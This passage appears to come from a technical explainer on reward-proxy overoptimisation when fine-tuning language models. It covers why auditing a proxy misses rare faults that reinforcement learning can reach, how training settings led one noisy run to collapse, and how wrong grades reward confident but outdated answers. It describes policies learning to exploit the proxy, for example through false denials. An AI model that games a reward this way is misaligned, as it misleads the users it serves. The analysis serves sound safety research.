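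Gao and colleagues found that quality follows different curves under best-of-n and reinforcement learning, so a simpler limit of 1.8 nats of KL divergence does not carry over from one to the other. The proxy score is also only a rough marker, so the later checks use people. The first 20 or so steps should also show how often all the scores in a group tie, because ties left the outcome-only run with too little training signal. Confidence rewards change with the policy, so they need a deliberately accelerated run, such as the Model Collapse Step, instead of the fixed probes.

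### Failures that an audit cannot reveal

Best-of-n only chooses among answers sampled from the original policy. A fault that occurs once in a million answers has about a 1% chance of appearing among the 12,800 in this example. Reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step, and each change can make further faults more likely, so training may reach outputs too rare to appear in any sample of practical size from the original policy. A trial run or an adversarial search can find some of these outputs, but it covers only the paths it happens to take.

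An audit of the proxy also doesn't test the training algorithm. In an early version of Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, with smaller groups, larger updates and no limit on the size of the gradient, the run with 15% noise collapsed to a true quality of about 0.08. With the final settings, it ended at 0.68. Both runs used the same proxy, so the selection error was the same.

The average gap depends on which probes the developer chooses. Adding more answers like the false denial would make the shoe shop's proxy look more optimistic, while adding more short, accurate ones would make it look less so. The gap for each kind of answer is more informative than the average, particularly for faults the policy could easily learn.

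Finally, the audit depends on the grades being correct. If the shop's employee does not know that the returns policy changed last month, both the employee and the proxy will give full marks to a confident answer based on the old policy. The selection error will then be zero even though the answer misleads customers.
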